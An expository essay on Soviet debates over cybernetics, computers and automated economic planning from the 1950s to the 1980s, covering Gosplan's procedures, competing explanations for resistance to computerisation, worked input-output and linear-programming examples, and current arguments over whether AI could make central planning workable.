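# Soviet debates on cybernetics, computers and automated planning, 1950s–1980s, and how institutions respond to labour-saving technology

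## How Soviet planning worked, and five explanations for refusing a machine

From the 1950s to the 1980s, people in the Soviet Union argued over how much of a planned economy computers and mathematical methods should run. The arguments began with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. In Soviet use the word came to cover most computing and mathematical modelling. Philosophers disputed whether machines could think, and economists disputed whether a formula could set a price. Officials and factory managers had a more personal stake, because the machines did work that they and their staffs were paid to do, such as adding up returns, comparing supplies with demands and checking one table against another.

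When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, it had many computers but no national network for managing its economy. A popular explanation is that planners and ministers wrecked the project to protect their own positions. If that is right, the Soviet case is strong evidence that educated elites block labour-saving technology that threatens them. But much of this account rests on the memoirs of people whose projects failed, and they could not know their opponents' motives directly. Archives hold records from the time, such as what the agencies wrote to one another and which machines they bought. Judging either kind of evidence requires some idea of who did what in Soviet planning.

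### Who drew up the plan

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, made the major economic decisions. Below it, the Party's Central Committee had departments for heavy industry, machine-building, agriculture and other sectors, whose officials monitored the plan at every stage. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, turned the decisions into figures. Сафронов (2021) sums up its role as "The Politburo decides, we calculate" in *Практики работы Госплана СССР в брежневский период*, a study of Gosplan's working practices under Brezhnev. The study draws on Gosplan's archive and two long interviews with Vladimir Kossov, who worked there from 1966 to 1981, mostly as deputy head of the department that assembled the whole plan.

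Two other central agencies took part in planning. TsSU, the Central Statistical Administration, collected data on what the economy had produced, and it later competed with Gosplan for control of computing. Its figures were partly judgements. Marxist theory divided output into means of production and consumer goods, but electricity, petrol, sugar and nails are both. TsSU issued coefficients for splitting such products, and two Gosplan offices applied them to the entire national product. The Ministry of Finance drew up the state budget, so an expensive project needed its support.

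Ministries in Moscow ran industry, each controlling the factories in one branch, such as coal or chemicals. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* puts the planners' task at 50,000 industrial units and 27,000 farms, and Reynolds (2017), in *The Soviet web*, puts the number of officials who tracked the economy by 1960 at three million.

The Academy of Sciences stood outside this chain. Its institutes supplied economic theory and, from the 1960s, mathematical models, but under tight limits. According to Treml, in *Western Analysis and the Soviet Policymaking Process*, economists could cite only statistics that the state had published or approved, and they could not depart from the official view of the economy. Kushnirsky, who built economic models at the Ukrainian branch of Gosplan's research institute for almost fourteen years before he emigrated, writes in *Soviet Planning* that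 Gosplan gave planning data to research institutes only by special permission, and only for topics that its own departments had ordered. He adds that researchers whose results Gosplan rejected could lose their jobs.

### One plan, down, up and down again

Work on each annual plan started in the first quarter of the preceding year, while accountants were still closing the books on the year before that. Gosplan's specialists drafted "control figures", which were rough output targets with ceilings on employment, wages and working capital. They had so little time that only the largest ministries could add much. Central Committee officials made the final decisions.

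Gosplan then gave each ministry its share of the figures, the ministry divided it among its factories, and the factories' planning staffs broke it into individual products. Factories bargained with their ministries for lower output targets and bigger allowances of labour and materials, because an easy plan brought larger bonuses and because their managers had learned to expect late, short or faulty supplies. Ministry officials pressed factories for high targets, but they had to answer to Gosplan if the factories missed them, so they usually took the factories' side when dealing with Gosplan.

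In the second and third quarters the draft went back up. Kushnirsky listed from memory 48 Gosplan departments that worked on it, most of them responsible for a single branch of industry. In the electric power department, for example, staff took the output figures sent by every industrial department, multiplied each by a norm for the electricity needed per unit, and added up the results to get the country's demand. Other departments kept material balances, tables that compared the expected supply of one product with all its planned uses. According to Kossov, Gosplan kept about a thousand of these and the State Supply Committee another ten thousand. Officials at each level also used norms to redo the calculations of the level below, because they did not trust what it reported. A change that affected another department's figures needed the signed consent of that department's head.

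Towards the end of drafting, ministers and the heads of the republics' planning committees came day after day with retinues, diagrams and tables to ask for more resources. Gosplan had kept back a reserve for these requests. Planners argued even over population figures. For the 1976–1980 plan, the Ukrainian planners forecast a larger population for their republic than Moscow did, because more inhabitants would bring it a larger consumption fund. The final figure was close to Moscow's.

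After Gosplan's board, the Central Committee staff, the government, the Politburo and the Supreme Soviet (the parliament) had approved the draft, it was sent down again, this time as orders. Gosplan made direct calculations for only about 40 percent of products, and in broad groups, so somebody had to split the totals into the exact goods that each factory would make. No formula gives a unique way to do this. The detailed five-year plan filled a stack of volumes a metre and a half high, and its tables, like those of the yearly plans, had to reach thousands of addresses. As the last step, staff cut the tables into strips, posted them in envelopes and checked that they had arrived. Kossov recalled that this took more than three weeks and that factories therefore worked through most of January without knowing their targets for the year.

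For the rest of the year the same people monitored results and wrote reports for Party officials, which Kushnirsky says took up a large part of the experts' time. Much of the planning cycle was arithmetic and paperwork that a machine could in principle take over, but it also involved a lot of bargaining and unwritten knowledge. A chief specialist at Gosplan knew every factory in the country that made his product, including its managers and equipment, and passed this knowledge on to a younger colleague by word of mouth. If he retired before doing so, some of it was lost.

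### From Stalin's death to Gorbachev

The chain was not the same throughout. The changes that matter most for the arguments over computers are these:

- 1953: Stalin dies. Nikita Khrushchev emerges as leader over the next few years.
- 1955: The government splits Gosplan, leaving it the long-term plans and giving the yearly ones to a separate commission.
- 1957: Khrushchev abolishes most industrial ministries and puts factories under regional economic councils. Nikolai Baibakov, the head of Gosplan, does not support the change and loses his post.
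- 1964: The Party leadership removes Khrushchev. Leonid Brezhnev takes over the Party and Aleksei Kosygin the government.
- 1965: A reform brings back the industrial ministries and lets factories keep larger bonus funds, tied to sales instead of gross output. Baibakov returns to Gosplan and stays for twenty years.
- 1973: A decree merges the layers of management between ministry and factory.
- 1979: A further decree makes labour productivity, measured as net output per employee, one of the tests of a factory's work.
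- 1982: Brezhnev dies.
- 1985: Mikhail Gorbachev becomes leader and soon starts to loosen central planning. The Soviet Union dissolves in 1991.

Kushnirsky thought the 1965 reform centralised the Soviet economy, though Western economists mostly read it as a step towards decentralisation. He argued that some fifty ministries and departments in Moscow gained sole control over the distribution of materials and money, while the factories' new freedoms soon shrank. This matters for the history of computers because, on his reading, the ministries of the Brezhnev years were powerful bodies whose officials could remember their recent abolition.

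### Do elites block machines that threaten them?

The best-known formal version of the claim is Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). They ask why rulers would ever refuse a better technology when they could tax a richer country more heavily. Their answer is the "political replacement effect", in which adopting the technology makes rulers more likely to lose power, and the tax revenue with it.

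The model has one ruler and many citizens. Output equals the state of technology, *A*. The ruler can adopt an innovation that raises it to *αA*, with *α* greater than 1. Adoption is free, so expense cannot be a reason for refusing. Citizens can replace the ruler, who then gets nothing. Replacement costs them *zA* if the ruler has left technology alone and *z′A* if he has changed it. Both *z* and *z′* vary at random, but *z′* tends to be lower. Without that gap, citizens would be better disposed to a ruler who had made them richer, and no ruler would block an innovation.

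Acemoglu and Robinson give two reasons why innovation might make a ruler easier to remove. It may enrich a rival group, as industry enriched the nineteenth-century bourgeoisie, or it may leave the ruler unsure who is dangerous. As an example of the second, suppose a ruler has 100 units of troops and ten regions, and knows which two are rebellious. He posts 50 units to each of those two. After an economic upheaval, two regions are still rebellious, but he no longer knows which, so he has to post 10 units to each of the ten regions. Each rebellious region then faces a fifth as many troops as before.

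The model's most distinctive prediction is that rulers block innovation most when they have some grip on power but reason to worry about losing it. A ruler facing fierce competition innovates because he will fall otherwise, and a thoroughly secure one innovates because he has nothing to fear from the turbulence. Rulers also block more when office is more lucrative and less when a foreign enemy threatens. Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Russia and Austria-Hungary industrialised slowly, while Britain and Germany, where the landed aristocracy felt safe, got a quicker start.

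The model fits Soviet computing awkwardly. After 1964 the Politburo had no organised rival at home and a very strong one abroad, and the model predicts adoption in both conditions. The ministries look more like the model's anxious ruler in the middle, but the theory is about who governs a state, and applying it to offices inside one stretches it. Acemoglu and Robinson also separate their thesis from the older idea that groups block machines to protect their incomes. A group strong enough to block a change, and sure of keeping that strength, could allow it and take a share of the gains. A planner who fears for his salary has no such power over the gains, so his case belongs to the older idea.

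More recently, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey has used the Soviet Union as a warning about artificial intelligence. His *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) describes how Khrushchev founded Zelenograd, outside Moscow, as an answer to Silicon Valley. Frey argues that it had enough talent but failed because of "institutions inhospitable to exploration", since Moscow officials directed all of its research. In *Why progress stops*, a conversation with Pethokoukis, he explained that Soviet officials could hold factory managers to account as long as they could compare one factory with another, but a new technology has nothing to be compared with. An aircraft engineer whose prototype the army turned down had perhaps two or three other places to apply, and if they also refused, the idea was abandoned.

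This explanation is that people with new ideas had too few places to seek support, and it doesn't depend on officials fearing for their positions. Frey does discuss vested interests in Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*. Asked for the chief villain, he said it varied from case to case and that people with something to defend are slower to launch what would undermine it, but his examples were Kodak and Google. He also told Pethokoukis that Soviet contributions to the computer revolution were "basically none", which is an overstatement, at least if proposals count. Peters (2009), in *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, found that the Soviet engineer Anatolii Kitov was apparently the first person anywhere to propose a national computer network for civilian use.

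The popular story is about OGAS, the national network for managing the economy that the cyberneticist Viktor Glushkov proposed. In The Calvert Journal's version, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, gutted the plan at a Politburo meeting in 1970 because it "threatened too many vested interests". TheArticle casts the ministries as the main opponents. In blunter retellings online, the planners themselves killed the network because they feared it would automate away their jobs. These accounts disagree about who was responsible, and a finance minister's motives for opposing a costly network may have nothing to do with a Gosplan clerk's.

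### Five explanations, and what would count for each

**Job protection** is the strict form of the popular explanation. It holds that people refuse a machine because it would do their work, and they would lose their posts, their pay or the value of what they know. It gains support if the opponents are the people whose tasks the machine performs, if their worry appears in their own letters and minutes as well as in their adversaries' recollections, and if they relax once someone guarantees their jobs. It loses support if those people order the machines for themselves, or if the fiercest opposition comes from offices whose work was never at risk.

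If Soviet administrators feared computers, they probably feared for their standing more than their wages. They had little reason to fear losing their jobs. When the 1973 decree abolished whole layers of management, Kushnirsky writes, nobody lost a job; the surviving bodies absorbed the staff, and officials reported a "relative staff decrease", which meant more work for the same number of people. But Kossov says that Gosplan's planners disliked the 1965 reform partly because it gave factories more say, which devalued the planners' skill at getting what they needed out of them. No computer was involved, but planners who resented a reform for devaluing their skill may well have resented a computer program for doing the same.

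The **doctrine** explanation is that people rejected a machine or method because it clashed with Marxism as the Party then taught it. For example, a method that derived prices from the scarcity of steel contradicted the teaching that labour alone creates value. If this explanation is right, we should find objectors with no job or budget at stake, objections that followed the theory's logic even where this was inconvenient, and a change of practice when the official line changed. It would count heavily against the explanation if the state condemned a machine in public and built it in private. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) describes how the Soviet Union did this, secretly pursuing military computing while it attacked the West for doing the same. (This also fits Acemoglu and Robinson's point about foreign threats.) Planners could bend doctrine too.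 The "law" that heavy industry must grow faster than consumer goods was supposedly fundamental, yet the plan for 1971–1975 reversed it, and the reversal failed for practical reasons.

The wording of an objection proves little about the motive behind it. Under the censorship that Treml describes, everyone had to argue in Marxist terms, including the machine's defenders and people who cared only about their budgets.

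**Agency rivalry** attributes the refusal to conflict between agencies, each of which wants its own computers and control of the data and money that come with them. Peters puts part of the blame for the missing network on "unregulated bureaucratic competition and infighting over resources". Evidence for this explanation would be an agency that fights a rival's system while building a similar one of its own, or a compromise that gives every agency its own machines and connects none of them. Rivalry could not explain why agencies turned down computers they would have controlled themselves.

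The structure of planning initially supports this explanation. A higher office could check a lower one only against the figures the lower one sent, so information was a form of power. Kushnirsky reports that norms and computers together let Gosplan do most calculations without waiting for the ministries, and that the computerisation programme was meant to increase centralisation. We would therefore expect Gosplan to have welcomed its own computers and the ministries to have disliked them.

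**Incentives** are the rules of pay and punishment that leave a person worse off for using a machine, even when his job is safe, he has no ideological objection and his office has no rivalry with another. *Dysfunctions of Soviet economic ministries* (2022) describes the Soviet case as what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which the people who carry out an order know more than those who gave it and want something different. Before 1965 factories earned large bonuses for beating the plan, so managers asked for low targets. The reformers then paid less for output above the plan than for output within it, expecting managers to ask for higher targets. Managers instead asked for still lower ones, because missing a target brought punishment and a bigger surplus over the plan made up for the lower rate.

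In such a system a computer that revealed a factory's true capacity would hurt its manager. One would expect him to accept the machine, use it for the payroll and enter the same cautious figures as before. New equipment of any kind was a risk. Gosplan's specialists, Kossov says, preferred proven technology because it was certain to meet the plan, and asked for too much investment because asking for too little might leave a factory half built. Kossov saw this as insurance, not corruption. This explanation can be tested by changing the rule and seeing whether behaviour changes. If managers kept refusing after the penalty was removed, something other than incentives was influencing them.

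**Technical limits** are an easily forgotten explanation. The machine may have been unable to do the job because it was too slow or too scarce, because the data were too poor, or because the work depended on knowledge that nobody could put into a program. Mises Wire's *Will Artificial Intelligence Create a Socialist Paradise?*, an article on a site hostile to planning, repeats second hand a quip by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that computers would need 30,000 years to finish one year's plan if every detail had to be checked and balanced. The quip is not a measurement, but it carries some weight because Fedorenko's institute existed to promote mathematical planning. This explanation would gain support if the machine failed even where its supporters had the money and authority to try it. It would be refuted if similar machines did the same task well in another ministry or country.

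More than one of the five explanations can fit the same event. Vladimir Bezrukov, who ran Gosplan's computing centre in the 1980s, told Сафронов about a chief specialist who looked over a computed solution to a transport problem. The specialist agreed that the programmers had done everything correctly, but told them that two of the roads in the solution were useless because the bridges there would not bear a cement lorry. A programmer describing such a meeting in his memoirs might remember an old hand who would not let the machine do his job, while the specialist would remember objecting to the solution because of the bridges.

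## Which parts of planning a computer could do

The programmers in Bezrukov's story calculated correctly, but nobody had included the two weak bridges in the calculation. On most days, Gosplan's work required both arithmetic and that kind of local knowledge. Two mathematical methods from the 1930s show roughly how much of the arithmetic a computer could take over. Planners could use input–output tables to find a plan that balanced, and linear programming to find the best one.

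### Balancing coal and steel

Planning needs so much arithmetic because industries use one another's products. Suppose an economy makes only coal and steel. Its final users, who need the goods for something other than making coal or steel, want 100 units of coal and 50 of steel. Each unit of steel takes 0.5 units of coal to make, and each unit of coal takes 0.2 units of steel, for pit props, rails and tools.

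A planner who orders only 100 units of coal and 50 of steel will leave the final users short, because the steelworks will burn 25 units of the coal and the mines will wear out 20 units of the steel. So he adds these to the order, which makes 125 and 70. But the extra 20 units of steel need 10 more units of coal, and the extra 25 units of coal need 5 more of steel, so the order rises to 135 and 75. The next round gives 137.5 and 77. The corrections keep shrinking, and the figures settle at about 138.9 and 77.8.

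| Planner stops after | Coal ordered | Steel ordered | Coal left for final users | Steel left for final users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rounds | 100 | 50 | 75 | 30 |
| one round | 125 | 70 | 90 | 45 |
| two rounds | 135 | 75 | 97.5 | 48 |
| three rounds | 137.5 | 77 | 99 | 49.5 |
| (exact answer) | 138.9 | 77.8 | 100 | 50 |

If the planner stops after one round, he has allowed only for what each industry needs directly, and both goods are still a tenth short. The damage then depends on who goes without. If the mines deliver the full 100 units of coal planned for final users, the steelworks get 25 units instead of 35 and can make only 50 units of steel instead of 70. The mines need 25 of those, which leaves final users with 25, half of what they were promised. They would have been five units short anyway, and the steelworks' ten missing units of coal add another twenty to the shortfall.

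A round takes a minute with two products, but with a thousand, every department that uses steel has to revise its tables when the steel target changes, and those revisions force other departments to revise theirs. A planner who was short of time had cruder ways to make the table balance on paper. He could order the steelworks to use less coal per unit, or take the coal from a user whom nobody powerful would defend.

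It is uncertain how many rounds of calculation Gosplan did. Veduta, in *Some Lessons on Planning for the Twenty-First Century*, writes that Gosplan and the industries repeated the calculation until the figures matched to a set accuracy, and that this method served the country well in the Second World War. Veduta is a Moscow economist who defends Soviet planning, and her description sounds more like how the method was meant to work than how it usually did. At least in the Brezhnev years, the yearly calendar left little time for repeats. Even Veduta thinks the method broke down in the 1950s, because the economy made more products with more links among them and people could not complete enough rounds by hand. Soviet economists gave a similar reason at the time. *Problems in Applying Mathematical Methods and Electronic Computers in Planning*, from the period of the Party's 1961 draft programme,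 described planning by computer as a pressing problem because of the growing scale of production.

### One calculation instead of many rounds

An input–output table shows how much of each product goes into making every other. For coal and steel it has only two entries that matter, 0.5 and 0.2. If *x* is total coal and *y* total steel, then

*x* = 100 + 0.5*y*

*y* = 50 + 0.2*x*

Putting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 125 + 0.1*x*, so 0.9*x* = 125 and *x* is 138.9. Steel is then 77.8, found without any rounds. For any number of products, total output equals what the industries use up plus what final users want. In matrix notation this is *x* = *Ax* + *d*, where *A* is the table and *d* is final demand, which rearranges to (*I* − *A*)*x* = *d*. The planner's rounds solve the same equation more slowly. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020), a proposal for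 computerised planning, uses the same rounds in software. The program starts from final demand, adds what the industries need to produce it, then adds what they need to produce that, and so on until the additions become negligible.

Solving the table gives a planner both a plan and the total inputs, direct and indirect, needed for each unit delivered to final users. Here one unit of steel for a final user takes 1.11 units of steel and 0.56 of coal in total, and one unit of coal takes 1.11 of coal and 0.22 of steel. If the army then asks for 10 more units of steel, a planner needs only two multiplications to find that the country must produce 11.1 more steel and 5.6 more coal. Someone balancing by hand would have to start the rounds again. A planner who doesn't have time to recalculate can't offer the Politburo several versions of a plan to choose from.

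Veduta describes a Soviet "balance of the national economy" for 1924, which brought the most important product flows together in a single table. The economist Wassily Leontief turned such tables into a mathematical method in the United States in the 1930s. Stalin dismissed the Soviet version as "a game of numbers". Some historians think he disliked it because it exposed the imbalances that forced industrialisation would cause. Veduta thinks he dismissed it because he wanted a way to reach strategic goals and believed the table only described the economy as it was.

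The equation also calculates total output from final demand, whereas Soviet plans tended to begin with targets for key industries. Samothrakis repeats a claim that Soviet authorities regarded planning from final demand as "bourgeois". But the table can also be used in the other direction. If the Politburo orders 125 units of coal and 70 of steel, subtracting what the industries themselves use leaves 90 and 45 for everyone else. A leader committed to his steel target might not want to see the second figure.

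Input–output tables have weaknesses as planning tools. The simplest version assumes that doubling output doubles every input, including labour. It also leaves out time, so a mine that takes six years to dig counts as available at once. It assumes there is only one way to make each product, so the planner cannot use it to choose between production methods.

### Choosing the best plan

Factories can usually choose how to use their resources. In 1938, engineers from a plywood trust asked the Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to get the most output within their technical constraints (Boldyrev 2024, *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century*). He saw that many other planning questions had the same form and published a small book about them in 1939. In each, the planner wants to make some quantity as large as possible within certain limits, and the relationships are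 linear, so twice as much of a product uses twice as much of every resource and is worth twice as much. George Dantzig, Tjalling Koopmans and others developed the method in America in the 1940s, and it became known as linear programming.

Suppose a workshop has 100 machine-hours and 150 units of timber. Product A takes one machine-hour and two units of timber and is worth 3. Product B takes one machine-hour and one unit of timber and is worth 2. The problem is to

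maximise 3A + 2B, subject to A + B ≤ 100 and 2A + B ≤ 150.

The best plan is to make 50 of each product, which uses all the machine-hours and timber and is worth 250. A is worth more than B for the same machine time, but making only A would use up the timber after 75 units, leave 25 machine-hours idle and produce 225. Making only B would use all the machine-hours, leave 50 units of timber and produce 200. The manager can check that no plan is worth more than 250 without trying every alternative. Adding the machine-hour limit, A + B ≤ 100, to the timber limit, 2A + B ≤ 150, gives 3A + 2B ≤ 250, and 3A + 2B is the value he wants to maximise.

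With one more unit of timber, the best plan becomes 51 of A and 49 of B, worth 251. With one more machine-hour instead, it becomes 49 of A and 52 of B, also worth 251. An extra unit of either resource therefore adds 1 to the value of the best plan, and this increase is the resource's shadow price. The same calculation produces both the plan and the prices. Kantorovich later called these prices "objectively determined valuations".

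Without a price on timber, the person deciding what to make treats it as free, which is how the manager ended up at 225. With both resources priced at 1, a unit of A costs 3 to make and is worth 3, and a unit of B costs 2 and is worth 2. Suppose an engineer proposes a product C, worth 3.5, that takes one machine-hour and three units of timber. It is worth more than A or B, but its resources cost 4, so the workshop should turn it down. The engineer can work this out from the two prices, without seeing the rest of the plan. Likewise, a forestry official deciding whether to open a new tract can tell that another unit of timber is worth having if it costs less than 1 to bring in.

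The price changes with the supply. Below 100 units of timber, the workshop has machine-hours to spare, and an extra unit of timber is worth 2. Between 100 and 200, it is worth 1. Above 200, there is more timber than the machines can use, and an extra unit is worth nothing. An official price that stays fixed for years will be wrong for much of that time. The manager also can't work out how much to make from prices alone. At a price of 1 for each resource, both products exactly cover their costs, so he has no reason to pick 50 of each over some other mix, and someone has to give him the quantities.

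None of this depends on private ownership. Boldyrev quotes the British economist John Hicks, who wrote in 1960 that something like a price system is present in any problem of getting the most out of limited means, and that competition only makes the prices visible. But Kantorovich based the prices of resources such as timber and land on scarcity rather than labour, which put him at odds with the political economists for years.

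On a small problem the method could be quick to use. Kutateladze (2011), in *Mathematics and Economics of Leonid Kantorovich*, describes how Kantorovich and a group of young mathematicians modelled a taxi fleet in the 1960s. Under the old fares, short rides earned too little. The new fares combined a charge for getting in with a lower rate per kilometre, and at once short trips became profitable and the fleets more efficient. The problem involved only one kind of business, whose prices the state already set, and nobody had to agree on a plan for the whole country first.

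### What the computers of the time could handle

Gosplan kept about a thousand material balances, so a table of them would have about a million cells. Solving the equations by substituting one into the next takes about 670 million additions and multiplications. The M-20, one of the fastest Soviet computers when it appeared in the late 1950s, did roughly 20,000 operations a second and would have needed more than nine hours. Its main memory held only 4,096 numbers, so it would have spent much more time moving numbers to and from magnetic drums and tape. The BESM-6, which came into use in the late 1960s, did about a million operations a second and would have needed eleven minutes, plus the time to move data.

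The work of solving the balances grows with the cube of the number of products. The BESM-6 would have needed nearly eight days for ten thousand balances, about as many as the State Supply Committee kept, and some 21,000 years for a million products, not far from the 30,000 years in Fedorenko's quip.

Balancing a plan takes far less calculation than the schoolbook method requires, because each product uses few of the others and most of the cells are therefore empty. If each of a million products uses a hundred others, one round of the planner's own procedure takes 200 million operations. If every round halves the remaining error, ten rounds cut it to about a thousandth. That is about half an hour of calculation on a BESM-6, though reading the table from tape repeatedly would have taken many hours more. So the method that exhausted Gosplan's staff suits a computer rather well, and speed was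 a weaker obstacle to balancing a plan than Fedorenko's figure suggests. Finding the best plan takes much more calculation, and slow machines did restrict what economists could attempt there.

Someone would also have had to supply a hundred million norms and keep them up to date. Planners usually avoided this by grouping similar products together until the table was small enough, but this aggregation hides shortages. In the coal and steel economy, the mines need 27.8 units of steel as props, and final users might want their 50 units as sheet. If the mills roll 40 units of props and 37.8 of sheet, they meet the plan for total steel exactly, but the users are 12.2 units short of sheet.

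Because Gosplan guarded its figures, mathematicians outside it could invent a model but often couldn't find out whether it would have worked.

False figures were worse than missing ones, because a calculation with false figures still gives an answer. Suppose the steelworks needs 0.5 units of coal per unit of steel but reports 0.6 to be on the safe side. The equations then give a balanced plan of 147.7 units of coal and 79.5 of steel. The steelworks receives 47.7 units of coal but needs only 39.8, and the country mines nearly nine units of coal it doesn't need. A faster computer would not correct the error. An experienced specialist at Gosplan might have instinctively distrusted the 0.6 and lowered it, so a program that took over only his calculation could make the plan worse.

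### Goals and bargains

The workshop's plan depended on A being worth 3 and B being worth 2, values that did not come from the mathematics. If A were worth 5, the best plan would be 75 of A and none of B, timber would have a shadow price of 2.5, and an extra machine-hour would be worth nothing. Kantorovich's valuations are objective in the sense that anyone who accepts the same goal and limits will get the same prices. For a whole country, setting the goal means weighing housing against tanks and this year's food against next decade's power stations. Kutateladze points out that problems from social life often have several conflicting aims, which mathematicians can combine into one. They do this by giving each aim a weight, and choosing the weights is again a political decision.

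An input–output table has the same gap, since someone has to fill in final demand. A Russian news article from 2026 describes pyramids of tinned seaweed in Soviet shops. The 1981–1985 plan had provided for mass production because it was cheap, but hardly anybody wanted the seaweed. A perfect table would have given the exact quantity of tinplate for the tins without showing this lack of demand.

Bargaining is harder to classify. A program could share out Gosplan's reserve among the ministries by some rule. But planners also learned from the ministers who came with their diagrams at the end of each year, and a planner who had argued with a minister for ten years could tell roughly how much of his request was padding. If a published rule had replaced the meetings, the ministries would probably have learned to send in whatever figures got them the most under it. Overall, a computer could take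 over most of the adding, multiplying, balancing and copying, and it could also find the best plan for small, well-measured problems. Gosplan later built its own computer system, but it still had to get the figures from people with a stake in them.

### Whether modern computing removes the limit

Economists were arguing about whether central planning could work before computers existed. Between the two world wars, Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that a planner without markets could not calculate sensibly. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself and adjust them until supply matched demand. Hayek answered that the board would never have the necessary information, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it is never written down. Many economists thought this settled the debate. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based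 Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, thinks that advances in artificial intelligence reopened it, arguably because neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive reason why central planning is impossible in principle.

Calculation is no longer much of an obstacle. Samothrakis solved input–output tables with 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods, each good needing up to 2,000 others, in under 20 seconds on a desktop computer. He used invented data, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could collect real data. He writes that even opponents of planning now accept that computation is not the problem, and that the objection about knowledge is "still very valid".

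Some economists in China, including a few connected with state planning, think AI could fix the inherent flaw of the planned economy, according to a report in *The Economist* summarised in August 2026 by the Russian news site Vesti (Николаев 2026, *ИИ-коммунизм*). In their view, Gosplan failed because it could not analyse what people would buy, and modern machines can. Николаев names none of them and describes no method, so it's unclear whether they want computers to draw up detailed output plans or only to forecast demand. Detailed plans would reverse the direction of Chinese policy. The country's five-year plans have become less prescriptive since 1979, and the planning commission, which China had modelled on Gosplan, took a new name in 2003 (Harris 2026, *Plenums and Plans in China*). Some of the Chinese enthusiasm for AI concerns a different question. In *China’s AI boom is reviving Marxist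 economics*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Yanis Varoufakis describes Marxist economists who are excited because robots might make goods so cheap that they lose their exchange value.

Other Chinese economists disagree. Chen Yuyu of Peking University argues in *价格理论的复归* ("The Return of Price Theory", 2026) that AI lowers the cost of producing things and matching them with buyers, but also greatly increases the number of things that could be made. The difficulty then is finding out which of them are worth making, which still requires prices and real purchases. The seaweed planners couldn't have learned from a calculating machine that nobody liked seaweed. They might have learned it from a modern forecast based on shop sales, but only after the shops had tried to sell some.

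A similar argument began in the West that same August, when Martin Sandbu of the *Financial Times* wrote that AI might make a planned economy realistic for the first time. INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) reprinted part of the column for its members, who favour democratic economic planning. Sandbu hopes AI could predict what people want and what things cost to produce better than prices can. Streetwise Professor's reply, *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, is abusive but makes several arguments. One is that AI learns from past data, while machines break and workers find better ways to use them every day. This seems overstated, since a planner could collect fresh data daily, as Samothrakis proposes. A better argument is that if AI learns people's preferences from market prices and then replaces the market in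 allocating goods, it will have no new prices to learn from.

Samothrakis avoids part of this problem by planning only basic goods such as food, for which most people's needs are similar and change slowly, and leaving scarce goods and new inventions to the market. Factory managers would still have to report every day how much of each input they need, and the scheme assumes that everyone involved has an interest in cooperating. That assumption failed in Soviet planning, and a steelworks that gains a cushion by reporting 0.6 would have the same reason to do so if a neural network drew up the plan.

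Better measurement would help somewhat. A planner with data from every steelworks could spot one that burns far more coal than the others, unless they all pad their figures by the same amount. Meters on the furnaces would make it harder to lie about how much coal went in. But a meter records how much a factory used, and the planner wants to know how little it could have used. The manager knows this best, and he has little reason to reveal it if it will become next year's norm.

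Supporters of planning don't always trust data, either. Veduta, who wants a planned economy, dismisses big data as a spontaneous collection of indicators that will never correct an unbalanced economy. Daron Acemoglu, the economist whose theory is about rulers who block innovation, called it "a very big if" whether AI could do all the data work of a market, and added that even then he would worry about one authority having so much power (Acemoglu 2023).

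Central optimisation works on a large scale in electricity, as Streetwise Professor points out. In much of the United States, generators send a grid operator offers to supply power, and buyers send bids, for each hour and each place. The operator uses a method related to Kantorovich's to choose which plants should run, and the resulting prices at each point on the grid are in effect shadow prices. The companies that supply the figures stand to gain or lose money by them. Generators can overstate their costs, and the grids pay monitors to catch them, but a generator that asks too much may lose the sale to a cheaper one. A Soviet factory that asked for too much coal risked little beyond receiving less than it requested.

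## The campaign against cybernetics and its reversal, 1950–1961

The Soviet government ordered its first large computers in 1950, and that year Soviet writers began to denounce cybernetics as a fraud. Many Russians remember the denunciations as a ban. Крушанов (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР*, quotes a 2019 remark by the editors of a national newspaper that the authorities had banned cybernetics in the 1950s. If there was a ban, it would be the earliest case of Soviet intellectuals trying to stop a machine that did mental work.

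### From a *Time* cover to a philosophical dictionary

In January 1950 the cover of the American magazine *Time* showed the Harvard Mark III, an early computer, in military uniform, with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" In May Boris Agapov, the science editor of the Moscow *Literary Gazette*, replied with an article called "Mark III, a Calculator". He ridiculed the American craze for "thinking machines" and wrote that capitalists dreamed of replacing workers and soldiers, who might refuse to serve them, with obedient robots. He also mocked businessmen who wanted computers to process economic information. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) quotes his description of Norbert Wiener as an unknown who was old, very fleshy and smoked cigars. The historian Slava Gerovitch argues in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* that Agapov had not read Wiener's *Cybernetics*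 and knew of it only from that issue of *Time*.

Soviet research libraries then withdrew Wiener's book, and only a few secret military collections kept a copy. Later critics could hardly have read it, so they relied on Agapov. The psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky attacked cybernetics in a 1951 collection on the "philosophising henchmen" of American and English imperialism, and also in the *Literary Gazette*. Wiener had warned that computers would devalue the human brain as the industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, and he wanted a society with values other than buying and selling. Yaroshevsky treated the warning as something Wiener wanted, and wrote that "semanticists-cannibals" concluded from it that most of humanity must be exterminated.

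In 1953 the main Soviet philosophical journal, *Problems of Philosophy*, printed "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", signed "Materialist". In 1954 the fourth edition of the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience". Gerovitch and Peters together name eight hostile publications from 1950 to 1955. The whole campaign probably produced about ten, or about two a year, although Peters writes of a deluge.

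### How cybernetics could be both idealist and mechanist

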